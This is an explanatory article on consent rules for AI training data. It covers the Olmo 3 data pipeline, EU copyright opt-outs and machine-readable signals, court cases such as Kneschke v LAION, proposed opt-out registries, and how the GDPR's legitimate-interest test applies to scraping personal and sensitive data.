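# Consent rules for AI training data, their effects on model behaviour and values, and their enforcement

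## What consent means when a model is trained

Consent rules for AI training data are the laws, technical signals and research norms that determine whether a developer may use somebody's work, words or personal details to train an AI model. Developers train language models on trillions of words that people wrote for one another, mostly without asking the writers. Copyright law and web conventions let authors and websites refuse. European data protection law requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and research ethics requires participants to agree beforehand. These rules affect which text developers may keep and so, possibly, what the model knows and how it behaves.

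### From web pages to weights

Most large training sets begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Developers add pages collected by their own crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy web pages automatically. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated boilerplate reduced that to 9.7 billion. Deduplication also keeps a model from memorising text that recurs across the web, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

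The Olmo team then sorted the remaining pages. One classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics. Another scored its quality by how closely it resembled examples the team had picked, including real conversations between people and a chatbot. The team trained small test models on different mixtures to see which topics raised benchmark scores, and increased the share of science, mathematics and software accordingly. It also included pages with high quality scores several times. In one example from the paper, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% are included seven times. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Web pages supplied 76% of them, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

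Pretraining runs the model through this text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the model. A shorter stage, midtraining, follows with denser material. For Olmo 3 it included 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer text generated from Reddit posts, so a person's words can enter training in a form that person never wrote.

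Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates sample conversations. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. These methods use much less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, or about 180 gigabytes, compared with 23.7 terabytes for pretraining.

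These stages produce a file of weights. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes that translate works into "statistical representations of the world". Each page of training text shifts many weights by tiny amounts, and later pages shift the same weights again, so no page has its own place in the file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes, roughly a 1,700th of the text that trained it, so it cannot hold all of that text. It can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occurred often. But a developer cannot find a page in the weights and delete it, as the owner of a database can with a row. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) calls this the temporality problem. A person consents at one moment but cannot withdraw that consent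 in the same way, because the data's influence persists unless the developer retrains the model.

Olmo 3 is unusually open. Commercial developers disclose far less, though the EU's AI Act now requires them to publish a summary of their training content. One purpose of the summary is to help people exercise their copyright and data protection rights, as *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, partners' material, conversations from products such as ChatGPT, text generated by earlier models and tasks that professionals created for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists physical texts that the company acquired. Both describe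 the crawled websites only by type, such as document-sharing sites, so a writer cannot tell from either whether a particular page was included. The summaries are also hard to find, and the AI Accountability Lab reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it came across some of them by accident.

### Whose permission

Suppose a patients' association publishes an article on its website about life with a rare inherited disease. The association decides which crawlers may visit the site, but the freelance journalist who wrote the article kept the copyright. The article names a patient and describes her symptoms. It also quotes a second patient's answer from a university study, for which the patient signed a form that covered medical research but did not mention AI. The disease runs in a small island community, and readers will draw conclusions about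 everyone from there. A worried man then pastes the article into a chatbot, adds that his father had the disease, and asks what he should do.

That makes six parties with a stake: a website owner, a copyright holder, a person whom the text describes, a research participant, a community and a chatbot user. Their answers could easily differ. The association may welcome crawlers because its purpose is publicity, while the journalist wants a fee and the patient wants her name left out. Robots.txt, the file that sets which pages of a website named crawlers may fetch, can express only the association's answer, and often it doesn't express even that. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) surveyed websites in five European countries and traced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country, to the default settings of platforms and hosting companies. Lawenda calls this delegated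 consent.

Consent gets more complicated if a news site reposts the article. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-identical documents, they kept the most recently crawled one. Under a rule like that, the site whose permission counts may be the one the crawler reached last.

Images are harder to trace to their owners than text is. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators extracted the address of each image file but not that of the page displaying it. The file is often hosted by a delivery company whose name reveals little about the owner. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on an open Swiss model. Where a dataset gave only the image host's address, they wrote that filtering by domain was not technically possible, and they declined to treat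 the host as the owner.

A patient named in a published article has less say than anyone else involved, because a developer who never contacts her must guess at her interests. The Olmo team filtered its collection of academic PDFs by whether each document was of a type intended for the public. This rule allowed a conference paper to include its authors' names and employers but excluded a bank statement with the same details. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs it checked. The rule is sensible, but it would presumably leave the patient's name in a published article even if she objected.

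### What silence means

An opt-in rule lets a developer use data only if the person or owner has agreed, while an opt-out rule allows the use unless they have objected. Some laws permit the use even if they object. The UK government put versions of all three to a public consultation on copyright: a licence in every case, an exception with an opt-out, and a broad exception without one. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected the opt-out, which the government had favoured, and in March 2026 it withdrew its preference. Many responses repeated template letters, so the count is a poor measure of general opinion. But a survey in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) also found that 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent.

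Most owners never say whether their data may be used for training, so how much data is left depends largely on how a rule treats silence. Xu and colleagues calculated the difference for MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding the domains on their opt-out list removed about 2% of the collection, while keeping only domains in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. Most of that 96% would have been excluded because the database had no record of the domains, even though their owners may not have refused.

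Consent is only one kind of permission. Pistilli and Trevelin give the conditions for consent used in medical ethics: the person must be able to decide, must know what the decision involves and must make it freely. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, sets a similar standard and adds that people may withdraw consent at any time. It also recognises other legal grounds, such as legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the purpose is legitimate, the use is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. Copyright law permits use under a licence from the owner or under a legal exception, which applies without the owner's agreement.

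None of these can replace another. The patient's agreement to the training does not give the developer a licence for the journalist's article, and a licence from the journalist does not provide a legal basis for using the patient's health details. Using the term "data consent" loosely hides these differences. Lee and colleagues use it for any permission, including a website's terms of service, which suits a study of signals on the web but would not satisfy an ethics committee. Clicking "I agree" is not always informed agreement either, since users often do not know what a platform's terms allow, as *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* observes.

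Pistilli and Trevelin raise a harder objection, which they call the scope problem. A voice actor may agree to narrate audiobooks, and a model trained on the recordings may be able to imitate the actor's voice endorsing a politician. They argue that nobody can give informed consent to outputs that nobody can foresee. The argument is strong against consent in the medical sense but weaker against a licence, because two businesses can knowingly set a price on open-ended use.

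### Data that shapes conduct

Refusals matter for a model's values only if they affect alignment-relevant data, meaning training material that shapes its values, honesty or conduct. One example is text that describes how people and AI systems behave, such as novels, advice columns and news stories about chatbots that lied. A model trained to continue such text learns what tends to happen next when somebody is in trouble or has power over somebody else. Another example is text that contains facts and a range of views. A model cannot describe a subject honestly if it has no information about it, or describe an opinion fairly if its training data left that opinion out. A third example is human feedback, the ratings and corrections that post-training uses to favour some answers over others.

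The imagined article would count twice, because it shows how a family treats a sick relative and also contains medical facts. If the man with the sick father gives the chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, he adds feedback as well. The company can ask him directly for consent because he is its customer, but it has no contact with the patient. Some preference data now involves no human rater. Xu and colleagues had a judge model score candidate answers against a written rubric, so the values in those scores come from whoever wrote the rubric and trained the judge.

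People who warn that consent rules will lower the "quality" of data may be worried about different losses. One is coverage, the range of subjects, languages and groups that a corpus includes. Another is accuracy, whether its statements are true. A third concerns whose values the corpus reflects, which coverage and accuracy don't determine. A corpus of English medical journals would be accurate but narrow, and would mostly reflect the outlook of doctors. Adding patient forums would introduce errors, but also views that the journals leave out.

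The Olmo quality classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble helpful answers and chatbot conversations, not by their accuracy or range of viewpoints. The same pipeline had already removed every page not in English. A consent filter therefore acts on a corpus that developers have heavily selected for their own reasons, and that corpus, rather than the unfiltered web, is the fair baseline for judging the damage.

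### The arithmetic of refusal

Statisticians worked out the effect of such filters long before language models existed. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traced the idea to a 1934 paper by R. A. Fisher. Let $p(x)$ be the share of material of kind $x$ before filtering, and $a(x)$ the chance that a developer has permission to use material of that kind. Its share afterwards is

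$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,a(y)}.$$

The denominator is the fraction of the whole corpus that is kept, which is the average permission rate. A kind of material gains share if its own permission rate is above that average and loses share if it is below.

Rao's example was a collection of skulls from ancient graves. Capacity could be measured only in unbroken skulls, and small skulls seemed to have survived better, so the average of the intact ones came out too low. If large and small skulls had broken equally often, the breakage would have reduced the sample without biasing the average. Similarly, refusals skew a corpus only if permission varies with content.

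Some invented numbers show the two effects apart.

| Kind of text | Share before | Chance of permission | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Reference and technical | 30% | 95% | 31.5% |
| Everything else | 60% | 95% | 63.0% |

The corpus shrinks by 9.5%, and news's share of it falls by almost half. If every kind of data had a permission rate of 90.5%, the corpus would shrink by the same amount but its composition would not change. A study that reports only how much data disappeared therefore doesn't measure the change in composition, which is a separate effect.

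The formula extends to any trait that one can score, such as reading level or political slant. If $f(x)$ is the score, the filter moves its average by

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f] - \mathbb{E}_p[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(a, f)}{\mathbb{E}_p[a]},$$

the covariance between permission and the trait, divided by the average permission rate. With no covariance the average stays put, however many owners refuse. When $x$ stands for kinds of people instead of kinds of text, researchers call the resulting distortion consent bias.

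The percentage of the corpus that a filter removes also limits how many percentage points any kind of text's share can change. A 2% loss like the one in MINT-1T therefore cannot shift any subject's share by more than two points. But a language or community that supplies only 1% of the text could be removed entirely as part of that 2%.

Developers can repair some of this by repeating the data they may use. In the table's example, using each remaining news page 1.9 times on average would restore the old share. Ettinger and colleagues, who capped repetition at seven times, note that returns fall quickly after a handful of repeats. Where $a(x)$ is zero, there is nothing to repeat. Repetition also works only if the permitted news resembles the excluded news. If investigative newspapers refuse consent and celebrity sites give it, repetition will restore the share of news but not the investigative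 reporting.

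## How website owners and authors opt out

On the usual reading of European Union law, developers may copy online work for training unless the copyright owner refuses. A 2019 directive created this rule, and lawyers call the refusal a rights reservation. Owners, developers and courts still disagree about the form a reservation has to take.

### The European rule

Copyright lets an owner control copying, and a developer must copy a work before a model can learn from it. The directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out of that exception or exclude it by contract. Article 4 covers everyone else and any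 purpose, including commercial ones. It applies to works that the miner can access lawfully, unless the owners have "expressly reserved" them "in an appropriate manner". For works that are publicly online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example. As Lawenda points out, the directive does not ban contracts that exclude the Article 4 exception, so a website's terms may also rule out commercial mining.

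The journalist in the earlier example could therefore stop a company from mining the article about the rare disease, but not a university laboratory from mining it for scientific research.

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations. A developer needs the owner's authorisation to mine a reserved work, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). The policy requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

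Developers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the consultation text hosted by Open Future (2026), signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and that they will respect other machine-readable protocols that come from standards bodies or from general agreement in an EU-level process. The code leaves other appropriate reservations of rights in force, so an owner's valid reservation still applies if it uses a format the code omits.

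Member states wrote Article 4 into national law in different words. Of the five versions that Lawenda compared, the German one makes an online reservation effective only in machine-readable form, and the Polish one also requires metadata. The Czech and Hungarian texts specify machine-readable means, while the Slovak text does not require any particular form. On the wording alone, a plain sentence on a website could be valid in Slovakia but not in Poland, though courts must interpret every version in line with the directive.

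### What an opt-out looks like

Website owners and authors use five kinds of signal to opt out of AI training. The signals differ in who can set them, how much they cover and whether an owner can refuse training but still appear in search results.

| Signal | Sample | Who can set it | What it covers | Separates training from search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | `User-agent: GPTBot` then `Disallow: /` | Whoever controls the site's main folder, often a platform | A site or folder | Only if the company uses separate crawler names |
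| TDM Reservation Protocol | `tdm-reservation: 1` | Whoever controls the server or the page's code | A site, page or file | Not in the basic signal |
| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` | Whoever controls robots.txt | A site | Yes |
| Noai tag | `<meta name="robots" content="noai">` | Whoever controls the page's code | A page | Yes |
| Terms of service | "You may not use this site's content to train AI." | The site's operator | Whatever the terms specify | If the wording does |

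A crawler that respects robots.txt requests the file first, looks for rules under its own name and skips the addresses they list. The sample refuses only OpenAI's GPTBot. An owner who wants to refuse every AI company must list each one's crawler and add new names as they appear. The rules also can't let a crawler copy a page for one use and not another. *Balancing Discovery and Privacy* (Xue, 2024) warns that refusing CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, keeps a site out of search indexes built on the archive as well as out of training sets. For Google's own products, a site can refuse the name Google-Extended, which covers the company's AI services, and still admit its search crawler.

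Content Signals, introduced in 2025 by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, instead let website owners allow or refuse search, AI answers and training separately with a line in robots.txt. The line does not stop a crawler from fetching the page, so the developer has to keep track of the permitted uses afterwards. A platform can add the line for all its customers at once. Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops, did this in the late summer of 2026 with a default that allows search, refuses training and leaves AI answers unset. Lawenda found the line on about 60% of its Czech shops. Owners can change the setting, but a developer cannot tell from the line whether an owner ever looked at it.

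French publishers developed the TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep. An owner can put the opt-out signal in a page's code, in a single file for the whole site, or in the HTTP header, which contains technical details that a server sends with each file. The header is useful for photographs and PDFs, which have no page code. A second line can give the address of a policy with conditions for use.

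The noai tag, which the art site DeviantArt popularised in 2022, is a simpler way to ask developers not to train on a page. Terms of service can be much more exact, for instance by allowing academic projects and refusing commercial ones, but every site words them differently and puts them in a different place, so a crawler built to look for fixed codes will miss them.

All five signals depend on where the work is published, so picture agencies favour metadata inside the image file. CEPIC, their European association, argues that the IPTC format, which has carried rights information with photographs for more than 20 years, should count as an opt-out alongside robots.txt and TDMRep. Technology companies object that metadata is easy to alter and often disappears when somebody uploads a picture. De Champris (2026) makes the same objection in *Copyright & AI*, written for an industry-backed advocacy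 project, and adds that metadata cannot reliably show who owns a work. Both sides seem right, since metadata is the only one of these signals that can stay in a copy of the file, but many copies lose it.

### Registries for copied works

The journalist controls neither the association's website nor the news site that reposted the article, so cannot set most of these signals. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* describes a further problem with images. An image dataset such as LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions but no pictures. Its makers compile it once, from archived pages. Each developer who uses it later runs a program that requests every picture directly from the server that stores it, without visiting the page where the picture appeared. Robots.txt can influence how the dataset is compiled, but the download program would not usually read it. An artist's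 opt-out may therefore have no effect if it is made after the dataset is compiled, even if the pictures have not yet been downloaded.

Spawning, a company that makes consent tools, built its Do Not Train Registry for that second step. The registry lists the addresses of individual media files. Owners can add files through a search tool or a browser extension, or add everything on a domain. Developers who choose to consult the registry can check addresses in large batches while downloading, and Spawning's software checks for other opt-out signals at the same time. Because the registry lists addresses rather than works, an artist must register every copy of a work separately, and she may not know where all the copies are. The German technology association Bitkom (2026) included the registry in a July statement on existing opt-out tools, but it took its list from a 2025 study, so the statement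 is weak evidence that the service still operates.

Common Crawl's registry lists the legal requests publishers have sent it to exclude their material. Many users of the archive did not know about these requests before Common Crawl (2025) published the full list in September 2025 and promised to keep adding to it. Anyone who has already downloaded the archive can use the list to remove that material, although Common Crawl does not require it. The list does not include authors who have made no legal request.

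The EU has no official registry of AI training opt-outs yet. In July 2026 the Commission published a study that found one feasible. According to *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026), the study recommended a trial first, with a central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations.

The proposed registry would identify works by their fingerprints, which are codes that a program computes from a file's contents. A copy with a new name or in a new format still produces a matching code. The study favoured the International Standard Content Code, which combines several codes. One represents the content, another the exact bytes of the file, and a third its meaning, which helps to find similar works. An owner would compute the code and register an opt-out under it. A developer would compute codes for the files it had collected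 and discard any files whose codes matched an opt-out. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* points out that owners could change their minds by updating a single entry, and the change would apply to every copy. The change would not affect models that had already finished training.

Fingerprints would fix the main weakness of Spawning's registry, but they cannot establish who owns a work. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the study proposed a dispute procedure in which the registry would not "adjudicate ownership". STM, the scientific publishers' association, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and would not resolve how far AI companies comply. The Commission has said only that it will consider what to do next.

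The Commission's list of accepted opt-out signals has also stalled. The Commission consulted on possible protocols in the winter of 2025–26 and held a workshop on 2 June. Seven protocols were under discussion. De Champris reports that participants disagreed and that the Commission then postponed a second workshop, and Lawenda found no published list by October. On the developers' side, Bitkom's *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions* concludes that no candidate is widely adopted or mature enough to become a standard. De Champris also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. He would leave the work to internet standards bodies, which could improve robots.txt.

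Until the Commission publishes a list, signatories to the code have firmly committed only to following robots.txt and protocols from recognised standards bodies. TDMRep came from a community group at the web standards organisation W3C and is not an official W3C standard. A publisher who relies on TDMRep alone may well have made a valid reservation, but cannot count on every developer to look for it.

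### What courts count as machine-readable

In the leading case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that built an open dataset of 5.85 billion image and caption pairs. As part of building it, LAION downloaded images to check whether the captions matched. It took one of Kneschke's photographs from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

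The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception, which applied regardless of the agency's terms. The judges added, in a remark that did not decide the case, that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable because software could increasingly understand such sentences. Critics replied that the directive's preamble points towards technical signals.

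Kneschke lost again in December 2025 at the Higher Regional Court, which also considered the commercial exception. The court accepted that the agency's reservation could count as the photographer's own, which helps authors who publish through intermediaries. It said that a machine-readable reservation could use any technology, mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep as forms under discussion, and noted that it was disputed whether ordinary language qualifies. Kneschke had not shown that software could have recognised and acted on the agency's reservation in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. The law firm Garrigues reads the ruling as testing whether a machine can act on a signal, and notes that this test does not make different signals work together.

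If an opt-out's validity depends on current technology, it can change without anyone editing the website. A language model in 2026 can easily interpret a sentence that no crawler could interpret in 2021. Developers might then have to read the terms of millions of sites, which is now technically feasible but would take more work than checking a fixed code. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal in September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

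Other courts have reached mixed conclusions about robots.txt. In 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam found that a file naming only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient reservation of rights against a news monitoring service. In a dispute over a search engine, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection. The Dutch ruling suggests that a short list of well-known crawlers may not protect website owners against crawlers it doesn't name.

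The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles. He nevertheless took the view that the mining exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He also warned that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His advice does not bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations.

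Scholars disagree about the first step in that reasoning. Szpunar holds that training involves copying, so a developer needs an exception. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training encodes statistical patterns and does not in itself reproduce works. On that view, an owner might have nothing to reserve against the training itself, although the copies made while collecting the data would still matter. If training does reproduce works, Bonadio agrees with Szpunar that Article 4 permits it where there is no valid opt-out. The Hungarian court's questions about training concern whether Article 4 applies to it, not how an owner must opt out, so even a clear judgment could leave the dispute over machine-readability open.

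### Should silence count as permission?

Rightholders who want an opt-in rule argue that an AI company should have to ask before using a work, just as a publisher must ask a novelist before printing a novel. A 2025 study by Nicola Lucchi for the European Parliament made this argument. The news digest *EU-commissioned study on generative AI and copyright* (2025) quotes its criticism that the present rule "effectively treats silence as consent". The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lends the argument some support because it does not let countries make protection depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission has acknowledged that any opt-out registry must not circumvent that treaty.

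Rightholders also say that opting out is difficult in practice. In the UK's consultation, creators objected that individuals and small businesses could not keep opting out on every platform and for every copy. Organisations that collect royalties for artists told the Council of the EU that the forms of opt-out lacked standards and legal clarity. Some respondents were unsure who had the authority to opt out. For example, a songwriter, a publisher and a record label may all hold rights in one song.

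Developers answer that an opt-in rule would make most of the web unusable, including pages whose owners have no objection. As the Apertus 1.5 calculation showed, dropping every site whose owner's wishes are unknown can remove almost a whole collection. Most pages have no obvious person to ask, and finding the owner of an old forum post would cost far more than the post is worth. Companies that can afford large licensing departments would also cope better than universities and start-ups. If there is to be an opt-out system, developers want it to use one common format. De Champris argues that several competing formats would fragment the web and raise costs.

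The practical complaint is a good reason to repair the opt-out, and a working fingerprint registry would resolve much of it. The objection in principle would remain, because an author who had never heard of the registry would still be counted as having agreed. The developers' argument about cost is strongest for scattered pages by unknown owners and much weaker for newspapers, book publishers and picture agencies, which developers can identify and already license from. A rule could treat the two groups differently, or have developers pay owners through collective licences.

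Licensing helps owners only if they can realistically refuse. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises Szpunar for presuming that publishers can bargain, when no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that depends on Google for readers may accept terms that it would reject from a smaller company. Opt-in rules share this weakness with opt-outs, because a person with little bargaining power can be pressed to consent as easily as to stay silent.

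The choice between opt-out and opt-in rules would also affect whose work a model is trained on. An opt-out corpus leaves out work by owners who know how to refuse and care enough to do it. Judging by the incentives, an opt-in corpus would probably lean towards owners with a reason to agree, such as governments, open-access publishers and companies with something to promote. A stricter consent rule may therefore not produce a more representative corpus.

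### Outside the EU

The United States has no mining exception with an opt-out. Developers there rely on fair use, a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. An owner's refusal does not by itself defeat this defence. In 2025 one judge held that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use but that its use of pirated copies was not. Meta won a separate case because, according to the digest that quoted Lucchi's study, the authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments. American owners can still block crawlers technically or rely on contract law.

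British copyright law has an exception for non-commercial research but none for commercial data mining, so a company that trains in the UK normally needs a licence. The government has shelved its plan for an EU-style opt-out. But companies can train elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its main copyright claims against the maker of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after failing to link the training closely enough to the UK.

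Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its copyright law has allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial AI training, provided that the purpose is not to enjoy the work as a reader or viewer would. Owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Official guidance from 2024 suggests that this can include copying that gets around robots.txt, if the site's owner is likely to sell the same material as a database.

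A developer that trains its model in Japan or the United States and sells it in Europe falls under Article 53, so it must have a policy for respecting reservations made under European law. The Court has not decided whether European copyright law itself applies to training abroad, a question Szpunar discusses in his opinion.

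## When the GDPR allows training without consent

A copyright opt-out can protect the journalist who wrote the article about the rare disease, but not the patient named in it. Her rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable living person. She keeps those rights after publication. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, in *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Web Scraping for Generative AI Training*, stresses that being public is not enough to make personal data available for training. Developers also need one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is one, but most companies that scrape the web (copy its pages automatically) rely on another, legitimate interest.

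### What consent requires

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is freely given only if a person can refuse without losing out, so a company should not make a service conditional on consent to data uses that the service does not need. Specific consent covers a stated purpose, and "research and improvement" would probably be too vague to cover training a chatbot. To give informed consent, a person must know at least who wants the data and why. Unambiguous consent requires a clear action, such as ticking a box. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and people do not have to give a reason for withdrawing.

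Scrapers can hardly meet these conditions. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Caught in the web* that they have no direct relationship with the people whose data they collect and cannot obtain consent at scale. A single forum post may also involve several people. A member who writes about her mother and brother cannot consent on their behalf, and neither can the website's operator. Withdrawal of consent would also be hard to honour because a developer cannot easily undo training, a difficulty Pistilli and Trevelin call the temporality problem.

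In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the French data protection authority (CNIL) describes legitimate interest as the general basis for scraping, provided that the developer takes additional measures to protect people.

### The legitimate-interest test on a carers' forum

The main European guidance is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB brings together the EU's national regulators so that they apply the GDPR consistently. It adopted the guidelines for consultation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. So far it has published only the consultation version.

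The guidelines divide the legitimate-interest test into three conditions, all of which a developer must meet: purpose, necessity and balance.

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on a forum for people who look after elderly parents. Anyone can read the posts without an account. Members write about money, arguments with siblings and their parents' illnesses. Most use nicknames, but a few use their real names.

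A legitimate purpose is the easiest requirement for a developer to meet. The German law firm SKW Schwarz reports that the European Data Protection Board gives developing a chatbot as an example of a legitimate interest. The interest can be commercial.

Necessity is harder to show. The developer must ask whether it could build the same chatbot with less personal data. The Board suggests considering synthetic data, which a computer generates, and setting precise criteria for what to collect. This developer could skip the thread where members introduce themselves, and could remove nicknames, phone numbers and street names from the rest. But the result depends on whether the test applies to each post or to the whole collection. No single post is necessary, since the Olmo 3 team discarded more than 95% of the web documents it started with. If the developer only has to show that it needs a lot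 of text, almost any post will pass.

The third condition, the balancing test, usually decides the matter. According to SKW Schwarz, the Board gives particular weight to people's control over their data, their reasonable expectations and the risk that feeling watched will discourage them from speaking. A forum member who asked in 2014 how to bathe a confused father knew that strangers could read the post, but was writing for other carers and could not have expected a chatbot company to copy it. The post also describes the father, who never posted anything himself. If members think that every question ends up in a model, some may stop asking the embarrassing ones.

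The developer can improve its position with safeguards. The Board's suggestions include:

- leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping, and sites that by their structure contain certain types of data;
- filtering out categories of data before or after collection;
- collecting only freely accessible pages;
- deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible, and replacing names with codes until then;
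- making it easier for people to exercise their rights, for instance by honouring objections;
- limiting the model's ability to memorise and repeat personal data.

The law firm REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* gives two more of the Board's examples, a published list of scraped sources and an opt-out registry. It also describes a case that fails outright, in which the maker of a voice-cloning tool took no protective measures.

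If the carers' forum bars AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, the developer should leave the forum out of its training data. If the forum doesn't, and the developer removes names, filters out medical details and accepts objections before training starts, the balance probably favours the developer. If the developer also copies the members-only pages and keeps everything indefinitely, it would probably fail the balancing test. The test produces no score, so these are judgements, and another careful lawyer could disagree. The developer is the first to apply the test to its own plans, but it must document its reasoning for the specific use, as the law firm Sidley notes in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), so that a regulator can check it later.

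Robots.txt also matters under the GDPR, as evidence of what a website's users could expect. If a forum's hosting company bars AI crawlers by default, that setting protects every member, including those who would have agreed to training. Members who object to training must find and notify each developer themselves if the default admits crawlers.

### Disputes about the safeguards

A commentator in the National Law Review argues that output filters, which stop a chatbot from displaying personal data, shouldn't count in a developer's favour in the balancing test, because they only hide data that stays in the weights. Counting them, the commentator says, would make the test measure the developer's effort instead of the effect on people. The argument is persuasive about the data's presence in the model, but it underrates the harm of disclosure. A carer is better off if a filter keeps their family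 quarrel out of a chatbot's answers. The objection also doesn't apply to measures that keep data out of training, which deserve more weight than filters.

In comments filed on 30 October 2026, the American privacy group EPIC urged the Board to state more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, which EPIC believes is nearly always. It also criticised the Board's guidelines for excluding data brokers, companies that scrape data and sell it to others for many purposes. The guidelines cover a developer that reuses a scraped dataset, but not an organisation that only keeps datasets available for others and does not intend to train models itself.

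That gap could be large. Common Crawl seems to fit the description of an organisation that collects pages for others to use. The GDPR may still apply to it, but the Board's advice about choosing sources and filtering before collection would apply only to the developers who download its archive. Those developers can discard pages only after Common Crawl has copied them.

### Health, politics and other sensitive data

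Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data unless an exception applies. These include data about health, sex life, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership. A developer that uses such data needs an Article 9 exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6, and legitimate interest is not among the exceptions.

The GDPR's ban on processing health data has an exception for explicit consent. Another exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public, which may include what a carer writes under her own name about her own depression. It does not cover what she writes about her father's dementia, because he did not publish it. A patient interviewed for a journalist's article is harder to classify, because she may have agreed to the interview, but a developer reading the page cannot tell whether she did.

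No filter catches every such remark, so a strict reading of Article 9 could make large-scale scraping unlawful in practice. To avoid this result, the Board draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. A search engine cannot check every page for sensitive data before listing it. The Court held that the prohibition applies to the operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when somebody asks it to remove a link. The Board considers that this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, if the developer takes measures to avoid both collecting and spreading such data. Each developer must check whether the reasoning fits its own case. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, interprets this as requiring safeguards before, during and after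 training.

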